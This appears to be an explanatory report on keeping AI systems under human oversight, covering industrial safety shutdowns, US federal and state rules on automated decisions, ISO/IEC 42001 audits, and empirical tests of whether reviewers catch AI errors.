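Long before they used AI, engineers had to control processes too fast for people to manage. Their general standard for electronic safety systems is IEC 61508, which IEC 61511 applies to process industries such as chemicals and oil refining. Both standards concern functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to a dangerous condition. IEC 61511 uses the term "process safety time" for the time to harm.

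Under IEC 61511, a plant may use a safety instrumented system, which consists of sensors, a logic unit and a device such as a valve or switch that makes the process safe. The water company could fit the pipe with a separate pressure sensor that stops the pump. If the pressure takes five seconds to reach the limit, the logic takes half a second and the pump takes three seconds to stop, the pump stops after 8.5 seconds, before the pipe would burst at 12. The shutdown works the same way whether the AI, an operator or a broken cable closed the valve.

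The safety system has to be independent of the ordinary control system, or one fault could disable both. The AI should therefore be unable to change the pressure limit or switch off the sensor.

The standards also require a target for reliability. For safety functions that a plant seldom needs, safety integrity level 1 allows an average probability of failure on demand between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and each higher level, up to 4, is ten times stricter. For a simple system with one channel, engineers approximate that probability as:

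Probability of failure on demand ≈ λT ÷ 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures that nobody notices until a test, and T is the time between tests. With one such failure per 100 years and a test every year, the probability is 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.005, which is within level 2. If the AI wrongly closes the valve once every two years, the company can expect a burst pipe about once in 400 years (0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025 a year).

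| Valve closures by the AI | Shutdown tested | Expected burst |
|---|---|---|
| Once in two years | Every year | Once in 400 years |
| Once in two years | Every four years | Once in 100 years |
| Once a year | Every year | Once in 200 years |

A company installing new software might miss the case in the last row. The shutdown system is unchanged, but the risk has doubled because the AI makes the dangerous mistake twice as often. Someone has to redo the safety calculation whenever AI replaces a conventional controller.

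Putting AI inside the shutdown system as well would be unwise. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI for fault correction at safety integrity level 2 and above, and CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires.

The shutdown satisfies part of MANAGE 2.4 because it provides a tested way to stop a dangerous outcome, which is more than most written procedures offer. But it stops only the pump, and the AI may go on sending commands. To disengage the AI, the company also needs a switch that returns the pumps to a conventional controller, and a person responsible for using it. The shutdown also covers only hazards that engineers have foreseen. An AI system that gives one district low water pressure every evening may never come near the limit that triggers the shutdown, although it is plainly not working as intended. People have days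 to notice this kind of fault and can judge it much better than a pressure sensor can.

A shutdown system also needs protection from attackers. In 2017, malware known as Triton targeted the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The ISA/IEC 62443 standards on industrial cybersecurity call for dividing a plant into zones with controlled connections between them and separating safety equipment from the rest. They also require "deterministic output", under which a control system sets its outputs to a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation. The shutdown system belongs on site, for the same reason that the transport mapping put override controls in the vehicle and at the roadside.

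### Manual skill, alarms and authority

Equipment handles the fastest hazards, but operators still deal with slower ones, such as an overfilling tank, and run the plant when the AI is not in use.

CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It suggests training them to check the AI's outputs against other evidence, including vibration, temperature, voltage and their own senses. Reverting to manual control is also a poor fallback for a plant that can sustain it for only two days. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The figure appears in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, in which the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry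 group, argues for more attention to resilience. It concerns manual operation in general, and some of the other 85% could presumably keep part of their service going.

The water company could switch off the AI for one shift a month and have the operators run the pumps without it. This would keep the operators in practice and give the company measured response times to replace the guesses in its table.

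Operators can have less time than they appear to because alarms use it up. Suppose an AI fault detector makes 10,000 checks a day, two of which involve a real fault. It catches both but also raises an alarm on 1% of the healthy readings. Operators then get about 102 alarms a day, of which about 100 (98%) are false, even though the detector is 99% accurate. Under ISA-18.2, the industry's alarm management standard, about 150 alarms a day is an acceptable load for one operator, so this detector alone takes up two thirds of it. CISA accordingly advises operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones.

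The operator has only 15 minutes to spare. If eight other alarms come first and each takes two minutes, the operator responds after 31 minutes, and the tank has already overflowed.

Needing permission shortens decision time in the same way. An operator who telephones a manager and waits 12 minutes for an answer has three minutes left. The company should let the operator on duty disengage the AI without asking, and should not penalise a stop that proves unnecessary. Bypassing the safety shutdown should be much harder. Staff under pressure to keep the water flowing may be tempted to disable a sensor that has stopped the pump three times in a week, so a bypass needs a second person, a written reason and a time limit.

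### One forecast in a control room

A forecasting model can be passive or active depending on how a utility connects it. Suppose a regional power grid imports 380 megawatts (MW) over a line from a neighbouring grid. An alarm sounds in the control room at 440 MW, and protective equipment disconnects the line at 480 MW. A faulty weather feed makes the model predict a 120 MW drop in demand, so it calls for local power stations to produce 120 MW less. Demand actually stays the same, so imports over the line must replace every megawatt cut locally.

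In advisory use, the forecast for 6 p.m. appears on the operator's screen at 5.15 p.m. A fall of that size looks odd on a cold evening, so the operator compares the forecast with the previous day's demand and a second weather source, rejects it and leaves the schedule unchanged. The check takes five of the 45 minutes available.

In closed-loop use, the forecast goes straight to the power stations. The next table assumes that the operator needs one minute after the alarm to decide and one more to act. (It leaves out the grid's conventional automatic controls, which would also react.)

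| Limit on the software | Alarm at 440 MW | Operator's correction | Line disconnects at 480 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts up to 30 MW a minute | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| Cuts up to 10 MW a minute | 6 minutes | 8 minutes | Prevented; would be 10 minutes |
| Changes of more than 50 MW need approval | Never | Not needed | Never; imports stop at 430 MW |

At 30 MW a minute, the operator is 40 seconds too late. Slowing the software down gives the same operator two minutes to spare. The 50 MW limit works even better because it is the kind of safety threshold CISA recommends, where small changes go through automatically and a person has to approve large ones.

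The advisory arrangement does worse when the forecast is right and urgent. Suppose clouds are about to cut local solar output by 120 MW, at 20 MW a minute, and the model gives three minutes' warning. The line will disconnect five minutes after the clouds arrive, so the operator has eight minutes to approve using the batteries. An operator busy with another fault might take ten. Under closed-loop control with the 50 MW limit, the batteries supply 50 MW at once and imports peak at 450 MW, which sets off the alarm but keeps the line connected.

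For a model whose actions the utility can bound this tightly, limited closed-loop control therefore seems better than either extreme. But it needs different controls from advisory use, which depends mostly on the operator's proficiency and the review process (MAP 3.4 and 3.5). Closed-loop use depends on limits, a fallback and a working way to disengage the model (MANAGE 2.4). Switching between the two may take only a change to a software setting, but the utility should require the same approval as for a change to the equipment that protects the line.

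## Government agencies and state rules on automated decisions

US federal agencies must put safeguards around their riskiest uses of AI, whereas much of the AI guidance for water companies and power grids is voluntary. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies manage their work, set this requirement in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo usually called M-25-21. The memo dates from 3 April 2025 and replaced a similar one from the Biden administration. Agencies were still applying it in late August 2026.

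The safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memo lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including decisions about whether someone still qualifies for a benefit. The memo doesn't cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies need not follow the safeguards.

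### What M-25-21 requires

The memo never mentions the NIST AI RMF, but its seven minimum practices cover much of the same ground. Three of them are testing before deployment, monitoring afterwards, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. The other four bear more directly on oversight. (The table splits one of them, on human oversight and fail-safes, into two rows.)

| Requirement | What the agency must do | Closest general provision | What the agency decides |
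|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, likely effects and costs; obtain an independent internal review and a signature accepting the risk | Clause 6 of ISO/IEC 42001 | How much risk to accept |
| Operator training | Train and assess operators periodically on the particular system | MAP 3.4, Clause 7.2 | How often, and to what standard |
| Human oversight and intervention | Ensure that both are "suitable" for the use | GOVERN 3.2, MAP 3.5 | Who reviews what, when and with what power |
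| Fail-safe | Provide one that minimises the risk of significant harm | MANAGE 2.4 | Whether one is practicable |
| Remedies or appeals | Give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal | MEASURE 3.3 | When an appeal is appropriate |

The impact assessment is the strongest of these. The reviewer must have had no part in developing the system. The person who accepts the risk must see the reviewer's comments and sign the form, so there is a record of who accepted the risk if the system later fails.

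The human oversight requirement is binding, but it is hardly more precise than MAP 3.5. An agency could assign one caseworker to 400 files a day and describe that as suitable oversight. The memo recognises in a footnote that some safety mechanisms have to act before a person could approve them, as with the water company's pressure shutdown. The agency must still work out who oversees such a mechanism and who answers for it.

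M-25-21 binds agencies, but it states that it creates no rights or obligations for the public. A person who loses a benefit therefore can't rely on the memo itself to get it back.

The public also lost some protections when the current memo replaced the Biden version. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, finds that the Biden version required plain-language public notice, notification of affected individuals and, for AI that affected people's rights, ways to opt out. The current version relies more on remedies and appeals after a decision. This leaves more of the work to the person affected, who may not know that software was involved.

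### The deadline and two ways around it

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place. If a high-impact use didn't comply by then, the agency had to safely stop using the AI. Neither the NIST AI RMF nor ISO/IEC 42001 has a sanction like that.

A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer has certified it. People must be able to opt in and out where possible, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

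The chief AI officer, and nobody else, can also waive one or more practices for a particular system. The officer must explain in writing why compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must also report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary.

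Waivers seem to be rare. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that most agencies mentioned none in their inventories of AI uses. In one of the few mentioned, the Department of Energy waived the independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it apparently did not need a waiver.

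Changing a system's classification is easier. If the memo presumes a use to be high-impact, an official can write a determination that the use doesn't meet the definition and send it to the chief AI officer. The agency then doesn't have to follow any of the seven practices for that use, and no annual certification is required.

### What agencies have reported

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 AI uses at 41 agencies in the 2025 inventories, including 445 high-impact uses. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Outsiders can't check a safeguard when its field is blank. However, a blank field doesn't prove that the safeguard is missing, and agencies first published these inventories before the April deadline.

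Some agencies had supplied the missing information by the deadline or soon after. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage, according to FedScoop. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued anything that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed an independent review as unfinished. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

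The Department of Homeland Security updated its AI inventory only in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes several odd changes. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a traveller identity tool without giving a reason and deleted its description of the tool's safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence-plate tool back to "pilot", although the department said the tool had been in operation since September 2025. The Transportation Security Administration upgraded a screening tool to high-impact but marked the appeal process "not applicable". A critic at the Center for Democracy & Technology said the tool could stop someone from travelling or lead to their detention.

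The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses. In September its inspector general found that the agency needed better classifications for such uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

Agencies write these inventories themselves, and the entries are evidence only of what they report. An agency that enters "yes" under appeals may have an excellent process, or it may just list a postal address that nobody monitors.

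### When a reviewer takes the system out of the rules

Many of the disputes about classification are about the words "principal basis". The 2025 inventories contain 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Valerie Wirtschafter, who worked on the Brookings analysis, said many agencies gave the same reason, that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. She called the definition extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, argued that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

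The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the government, has since widened the range of AI uses that fall outside the high-impact category. In a memo of 27 August 2026, it told agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) quotes OPM's reasoning that if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work, the official's review provides the justification for the decision. OPM adds that the mere presence of a human would not be enough. Its chief information officer said that agencies had been too cautious.

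The argument is sound for any file that an official reviews in this way. But suppose software ranks 300 applicants and an official carefully reads the top 20 files. The decisions about those 20 people have a justification independent of the ranking, but the other 280 were rejected because of it, and no one looked at their files.

It is also circular in the same way as the bank's risk tiers, because an agency that assumes independent review no longer has to test or monitor the system. M-25-21 states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

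### California's test for human involvement

California defines human review more strictly, but there too, review that meets the definition takes a decision outside the rules. The definition appears in regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act, which apply to businesses and not to public agencies. The board of the state's privacy agency approved the regulations on 24 July 2025 (Wagner, 2025, *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope*), and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on that technology.

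Significant decisions are decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. A business that uses the technology for such a decision must give notice beforehand, explain on request how it used the technology, and usually let people opt out.

These duties apply only if the technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to decide "without human involvement". The compliance vendor Syrenis quotes the definition of human involvement in full. The reviewer must:

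1. know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

All three conditions are necessary. A handler who approves 400 refusals a day without opening the files does not meet the second, and a careful trainee who can only send a memo does not meet the third.

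| Question | California's test | GOVERN 3.2 | B.9.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the reviewer interpret the output? | Required | Not in its wording | Recommends training and an understanding of the instructions |
| Does the reviewer examine the case? | Required, with other relevant information | Calls for policies that define oversight roles | Gives human checking of outputs as an example |
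| Can the reviewer change the decision? | Required | Not in its wording | Gives authority to override as an example |
| What follows if the answer is no? | Notice, access and opt-out duties apply | Nothing | Nothing, since it is guidance |

The second row matters most because an organisation can satisfy GOVERN 3.2 with a policy that describes a reviewer's job, whereas California's test depends on what the reviewer does when making a decision. A landlord who refuses a tenant cannot rely on such a policy if nobody opened the tenant's file.

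The test still sets no minimum time per file, and the business itself first judges whether its reviewers pass. It has good reason to be generous, because passing removes the duties on notice, access and opting out. Anyone challenging that judgement would need records of what the reviewer saw and did.

A business that fails the test can still avoid having to offer the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer who has similar knowledge and the authority to overturn the decision. It then has to provide a competent reviewer only for people who appeal.

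### Defences for following a framework

Some state laws reward companies for adopting the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. The best-known example, Colorado's AI Act of 2024, never took effect. It would have given a defence to a company that discovered and cured its violation through feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, if the company otherwise complied with the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or with another framework at least as strict.

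Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, repealing the 2024 Act weeks before it was due to take effect on 30 June. Compliance guides that still describe an ISO certificate as protection under that Act are therefore out of date.

Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI law drops the duty to carry out impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) describes the new law's focus as transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. The law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The state's attorney general has until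 the same date to adopt rules on the disclosures it requires, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026).

Colorado's new law is lighter, but it may cover more decisions than the federal or Californian rules do. *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2026) explains that the law applies when automated technology "materially influences" a decision in areas such as housing, insurance and essential government services. If software recommends refusing a tenant, and a manager reads the file for ten minutes and agrees, the manager's review probably takes the decision outside California's rules, but the recommendation could still count as a material influence in Colorado.

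Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 149), which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, such as developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review process while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised AI risk management framework. ISO/IEC 42001 might well qualify, although the Act doesn't name it. The defence also applies if the company discovers the violation through feedback, testing or following state agencies' guidelines.

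The Texas defence rewards companies for looking for their own violations, which gives them some reason to set up the reporting channels in A.3.3 and MEASURE 3.3. But the defence doesn't depend on what a reviewer did in any one case. A company could substantially comply with NIST's profile, find a fault in its system in June and qualify for the defence, even though nobody had read the files of the people it refused in May. Alignment with a framework is evidence that an organisation has processes, but to show that a person reviewed a particular refusal, the company needs the file for that case.

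### A benefit stopped by mistake

Supplemental Security Income (SSI) is a federal benefit for people with little money who are disabled, blind or at least 65. In 2026 it pays a single person up to $994 a month, and recipients generally lose it if their countable savings exceed $2,000. The Social Security Administration runs the programme, and Brookings found 17 AI uses in the agency's 2025 inventory that support services and benefits processing. The system in this example is hypothetical.

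The software checks bank records, finds $3,100 in a disabled man's account and proposes to stop his payments. The agency sent him $1,500 of that money as back pay two months earlier. The programme's rules don't count back pay as savings for nine months, so his countable savings are only $1,600.

If the screen shows the deposits and not just the balance, a caseworker could catch this before anything goes out, and the man would never hear about it. M-25-21 presumes that a system for deciding continued eligibility is high-impact, but it doesn't require a person to review each proposed termination first. The agency could also argue that the caseworker's signature, not the software, is the principal basis for the decision.

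If the caseworker signs without looking, the next safeguard is the notice that SSI rules require the agency to send before it stops the payments. "We counted $3,100 in your account on 1 March, and the limit is $2,000" is more useful to him than "you have too much money", because it lets him find the letter about his back pay and send in a copy. Like the income figure in the nurse's loan refusal, these details take almost no effort to include, but here they arrive in time to prevent the harm.

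The man then has 60 days to appeal. His payments continue until the first appeal decision only if he appeals within ten days of receiving the notice. The table shows him losing three payments if he appeals after the ten days, on the assumption that the decision takes long enough for him to miss that many.

| What happens | Who has to act | Payments in the meantime | Cost to him |
|---|---|---|---|
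| The caseworker finds the error before the notice | The caseworker | Continue | None |
| He appeals on day 8 and wins | He does | Continue | Time and worry |
| He appeals on day 30 and wins | He does | Stop | $2,982 until the agency repays him |
| He never appeals | Nobody | Stop | $994 a month |

In the third row he gets every dollar back, but he may have lost his flat by then. A disabled person who was in hospital when the notice came could easily miss the ten-day deadline. And if he appeals early but loses, the agency can ask him to repay what he received while he waited.

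M-25-21 allows an agency to use its existing appeals process for decisions made with AI. The Social Security Administration could therefore truthfully cite its appeals process in the inventory, whether or not anyone checked the software's proposals first.

American courts have long had to decide how much review must come before the harm. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must have a hearing before their payments stop, because they may have nothing else to live on. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it held that a full hearing afterwards was enough for Social Security disability insurance, which doesn't depend on financial need. It also set out three factors to weigh: what the person stands to lose; how likely the existing procedure is to err and how much an extra safeguard would help; and the burden that safeguard would place on the government. An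 agency that measured its software's errors and its caseworkers' corrections would have much better evidence on the second factor than the Court had.

Appeals alone are a poor source of that evidence. Suppose the software proposes 100 wrongful terminations of benefits, and 30% of the people who get a notice appeal and win. Without earlier review, the agency learns of 30 mistakes, and the other 70 people lose their benefits without the agency noticing. If caseworkers catch 70 of the errors before notices go out, nine of the remaining 30 people win their appeals and 21 lose their benefits. Successful appeals fall when caseworkers catch errors earlier, but they would also fall without any review if the notices were harder to understand.

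## Auditing oversight and testing whether it works

To find out how many of the software's errors a benefits agency's caseworkers catch, someone has to compare their decisions with the right answers. The agency can't tell from successful appeals or from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certifier checks that the organisation has a working management system, but a caseworker can follow every procedure in that system and still miss most of the errors.

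### What a certification audit covers

Auditors would normally visit the home insurer twice before it received a certificate, according to the *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*, in which the certification company LRQA describes its own process. Stage 1 usually takes two days. The auditor meets top management, confirms the scope, reads the Statement of Applicability and considers whether the selected controls suit the risks. In Stage 2, the auditors check whether staff have put the documents into practice by visiting departments, interviewing people, sampling records and testing some controls. By Stage 2, the insurer must have completed at least one internal audit and one management review.

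The first thing to check is the certificate's scope. If the insurer certifies its marketing tools but not its claims system, the certificate is genuine but irrelevant to claimants.

Within the scope, the auditor can hold the insurer to its own procedures. Suppose the auditor samples 30 refusals above £5,000 and finds two that no senior handler read within two working days. That would probably be a minor nonconformity, which LRQA defines as a weakness that has not significantly affected the system's capability. The insurer would have to propose a correction. If the software had released every unread refusal for a month, the auditor could record a major nonconformity, because the insurer had failed to implement part of its management system. LRQA would then delay approval and return for a follow-up audit.

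A sample can also miss the problem. If handlers skip 5% of the files, a random sample of 30 will contain no skipped file about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). LRQA warns its clients that finding no problem in an area does not mean there is none.

The certificate lasts three years. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes annual surveillance audits that take a third of the time of the initial one and often cover only a sample of the controls. (LRQA normally visits every six months.)

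Auditors must consider effectiveness, but they measure it against the client's own aims. IAS's *Process Requirements* (2021), which summarises the international rules for certifiers of any management system, lists determining whether the client can reasonably expect to achieve its specified objectives as one of the audit's objectives. If the insurer's objective is to review all high-value refusals, it only has to read them. The auditor can ask for test results if the objective is instead to catch at least 70% of wrong refusals in a quarterly test. This second objective makes the audit harder to pass, and an insurer that is serious about oversight should choose it.

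The same rules state that such an audit "is not a legal compliance audit". A certificate is therefore weak evidence that a bank's refusal letters satisfy Regulation B, or that a deployer has met Article 26 of the EU AI Act.

### Rules for the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets extra requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces many of the standard's clauses.

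A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name. Otherwise it could certify a review process it had designed. An auditor who notices that handlers approve files in seconds may report this as something to improve, but may not recommend a specific solution.

The audit team must collectively know all 38 Annex A controls and how organisations implement them. It must also be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed people back to the relevant parts of the management system. This may be the most valuable skill the standard requires for auditing oversight, because it allows an auditor to start with a wrongly refused claimant and work back through the handler, the training and the procedure.

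The checklist's general list of auditing skills includes AI, management systems and the activity under audit, but not human factors, the study of how people use equipment and make mistakes with it. An auditor could meet these requirements and have little idea how to tell someone who reads a file carefully from someone who just leaves it open.

When NSAI, Ireland's standards body, plans an audit, it considers the number of employees involved in the AI life cycle, the system's complexity, the sensitivity of its use and its external dependencies. An insurer that leaves its claims handlers out of the employee count could get a shorter audit, with less time to interview the people who oversee the system.

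### Existence, operation and effect

The table applies three questions to the insurer's control on refusals above £5,000.

| Question | Useful evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Does the control exist? | Written procedure, job descriptions, a working "reverse" button | Whether anyone uses it |
| Did it operate? | A month's log of reviewers, decisions and times | Whether the handlers were right |
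| Did it reduce errors? | Handlers' decisions on files with known answers | Whether they would catch errors unlike those in the test |

A certification audit readily produces the first two kinds of evidence. The third usually has to come from the organisation, since an auditor who visits for a few days can't properly test its reviewers. A complete log doesn't show that reviewers read what they approve, because a team that approved everything without reading could produce an equally complete one.

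### Checklists and empirical tests

In their 2025 paper on Article 14 of the EU AI Act, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a range of approaches, with a checklist at one end. An auditor using a checklist confirms that the overseer knows about automation bias, has received adequate training and has a stop button. This takes few resources, but the auditor may assume that oversight works because every item on the list is present. It is also unclear when the list is complete, since one could keep adding items such as skills and shift lengths.

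An empirical test is at the other end of the range. Overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers could also compare two system designs, such as two ways of explaining an output. These tests provide direct evidence of effectiveness, but they need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. The results may not transfer to another workplace, and it is unclear whether an organisation should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff. There is also no agreed standard for judging some kinds of error. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that cannot all be met at once.

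Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and empirical tests, for instance by adding a test when the checklist gives unclear results. This would miss the most worrying case, in which the checklist result is clear but reviewers catch only one error in ten. It would be better to choose which controls get an empirical test based on the possible harm.

They also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the organisation justifies it afterwards. An organisation can reduce that risk by writing down the pass mark before it sees the test results.

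### What the UK regulator looks for

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, offers a practical middle course in its audit toolkit. ICO's *Human review* lists evidence that an organisation of ordinary size could produce:

- a log of overrides, with the reviewers' reasons
- a test plan with the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable error rate
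- caseloads that give reviewers enough time
- job descriptions and reporting lines that show reviewers are independent and can influence senior decisions
- test results that senior managers have received
- a process for re-reviewing decisions if one reviewer turns out to be unreliable

The ICO sets no figure for a manageable caseload or an acceptable error rate. But an auditor could compare the insurer's plan of 60 files per handler per day with the log, and ask what happened on the days when handlers processed 200.

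The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" as an option, where the organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information when they disagree with the AI. At the insurer, a handler might reverse a refusal and then see a false message that the policy excludes the loss. A good handler would check the policy. This tests whether reviewers stand by a sound judgement under pressure, rather than whether they notice a mistake.

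The ICO also covers errors that reviewers introduce. If reviewers' decisions feed back into the system, a careless reviewer can make its later outputs worse.

### Planted errors

AESIA would confine deliberate errors to test environments, but security screeners face similar tests during live work. Threat Image Projection software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the screener whether they found or missed each one. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends the technique to keep overseers alert when real failures are rare.

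The insurer could do the same with closed claims. Two experienced people would first agree on the right answer for each claim. The insurer would then change the names, add the files to the queue and block any resulting letters or payments, so the test would not affect any real claimant's case.

If handlers catch 35 of 50 planted wrong refusals, their catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81%. If they catch 140 of 200, the interval narrows to 63–76%, which is precise enough to judge a team. Judging a single handler on five files would be unfair.

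The test also needs correct refusals, because otherwise a handler who reversed every refusal would get full marks. The share of files with mistakes should be close to the real one, because people who find a mistake in every second file soon start checking more carefully than they normally would.

The choice of test errors matters most. A refusal that cites a burglary exclusion for a flood is easy to spot, and a test full of such files would overstate every reviewer's ability to catch errors. Mistakes that real claimants discovered on appeal are much better test material, although they exclude mistakes nobody has discovered.

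### Timed stop drills

A planted error tests whether people can correct one output. To test whether they can stop the whole system, the insurer needs a drill. It could send the supervisor a false alarm on a Saturday evening, reporting that the system has refused every claim from one postcode, and time the response.

Suppose the supervisor notices the alarm after nine minutes, takes four to decide, waits 12 for a manager's permission and needs two more to log in and stop the system. At 10,000 outputs a day, the system produces about 190 in those 27 minutes. Without spending anything, the insurer could avoid more than 80 of them by letting the supervisor act without permission.

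Timing of the drill should continue after the system stops, because refusal letters may still be waiting in a separate mailing program and claimants still need someone to process their claims. A sensible drill ends when the last automatic letter has been cancelled or accounted for and a handler has completed the first claim by hand. The insurer would meet the checklist requirement for a stop button whether the drill took two minutes or two hours.

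### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that people reverse. It is easy to calculate from a log, so managers and auditors like it. But it depends on three other quantities:

Override rate = ce + f(1 − e)

Here e is the share of reviewed outputs that are wrong. As in the claims-queue formula, c is the catch rate and f is the wrong-override rate. One figure can't determine all three. The next table shows three invented offices that each review 1,000 refusals and reverse 20.

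| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals before review | 20 | 150 | 150 |
| Wrong refusals caught | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| Correct refusals reversed | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Errors after review | 0 | 130 | 164 |

Office A has a good system and perfect handlers. Office B's handlers miss most of the errors, and Office C would do better with no review.

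An auditor could tell Offices A, B and C apart by having an expert reread 100 of each office's approved refusals without seeing the first handler's decision. The expert would find no errors in Office A, about 13 in Office B and 15 in Office C. Rereading the 20 reversals would then separate B from C, because 17 of C's reversals were mistakes.

Real systems raise the same difficulty. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Without knowing how often VioGén is wrong, nobody can say whether officers follow it too often.

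*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which the AI model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations, or 2.3%. A perfect reviewer would therefore have overridden it only 2.3% of the time. Twelve observations met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, or one for every ten of the model's errors. This ratio is much more useful to a hospital than the override rate.

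### Professionals who override a lot

A high override rate can mislead as well. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a study of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done.

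The researchers divided the professionals into three groups. The first group, of 460, had no AI. The second, of 474, saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The third, of 477, saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, even when a model's overall grades for two applicants differed by two steps. They followed the fair model no more than the generic one. But the generic model still changed their choices, since professionals who used it favoured men, while those without AI favoured women. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

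People rejected 45% of such recommendations, so they were thinking for themselves to a degree, but the discriminatory model still influenced their decisions. An auditor who saw the rejection rate might well miss that influence. To detect it, an organisation has to compare final outcomes across groups of applicants.

The experiment took place online, with average earnings of about €4 to €6, so it can't show how people behave when their jobs are at stake. The researchers' interviews with 13 participants give some idea of that behavior. The interviewees put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted better guidance on when to override.

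### Doctors with faulty advice

Medical experiments come closer to a planted-error test. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

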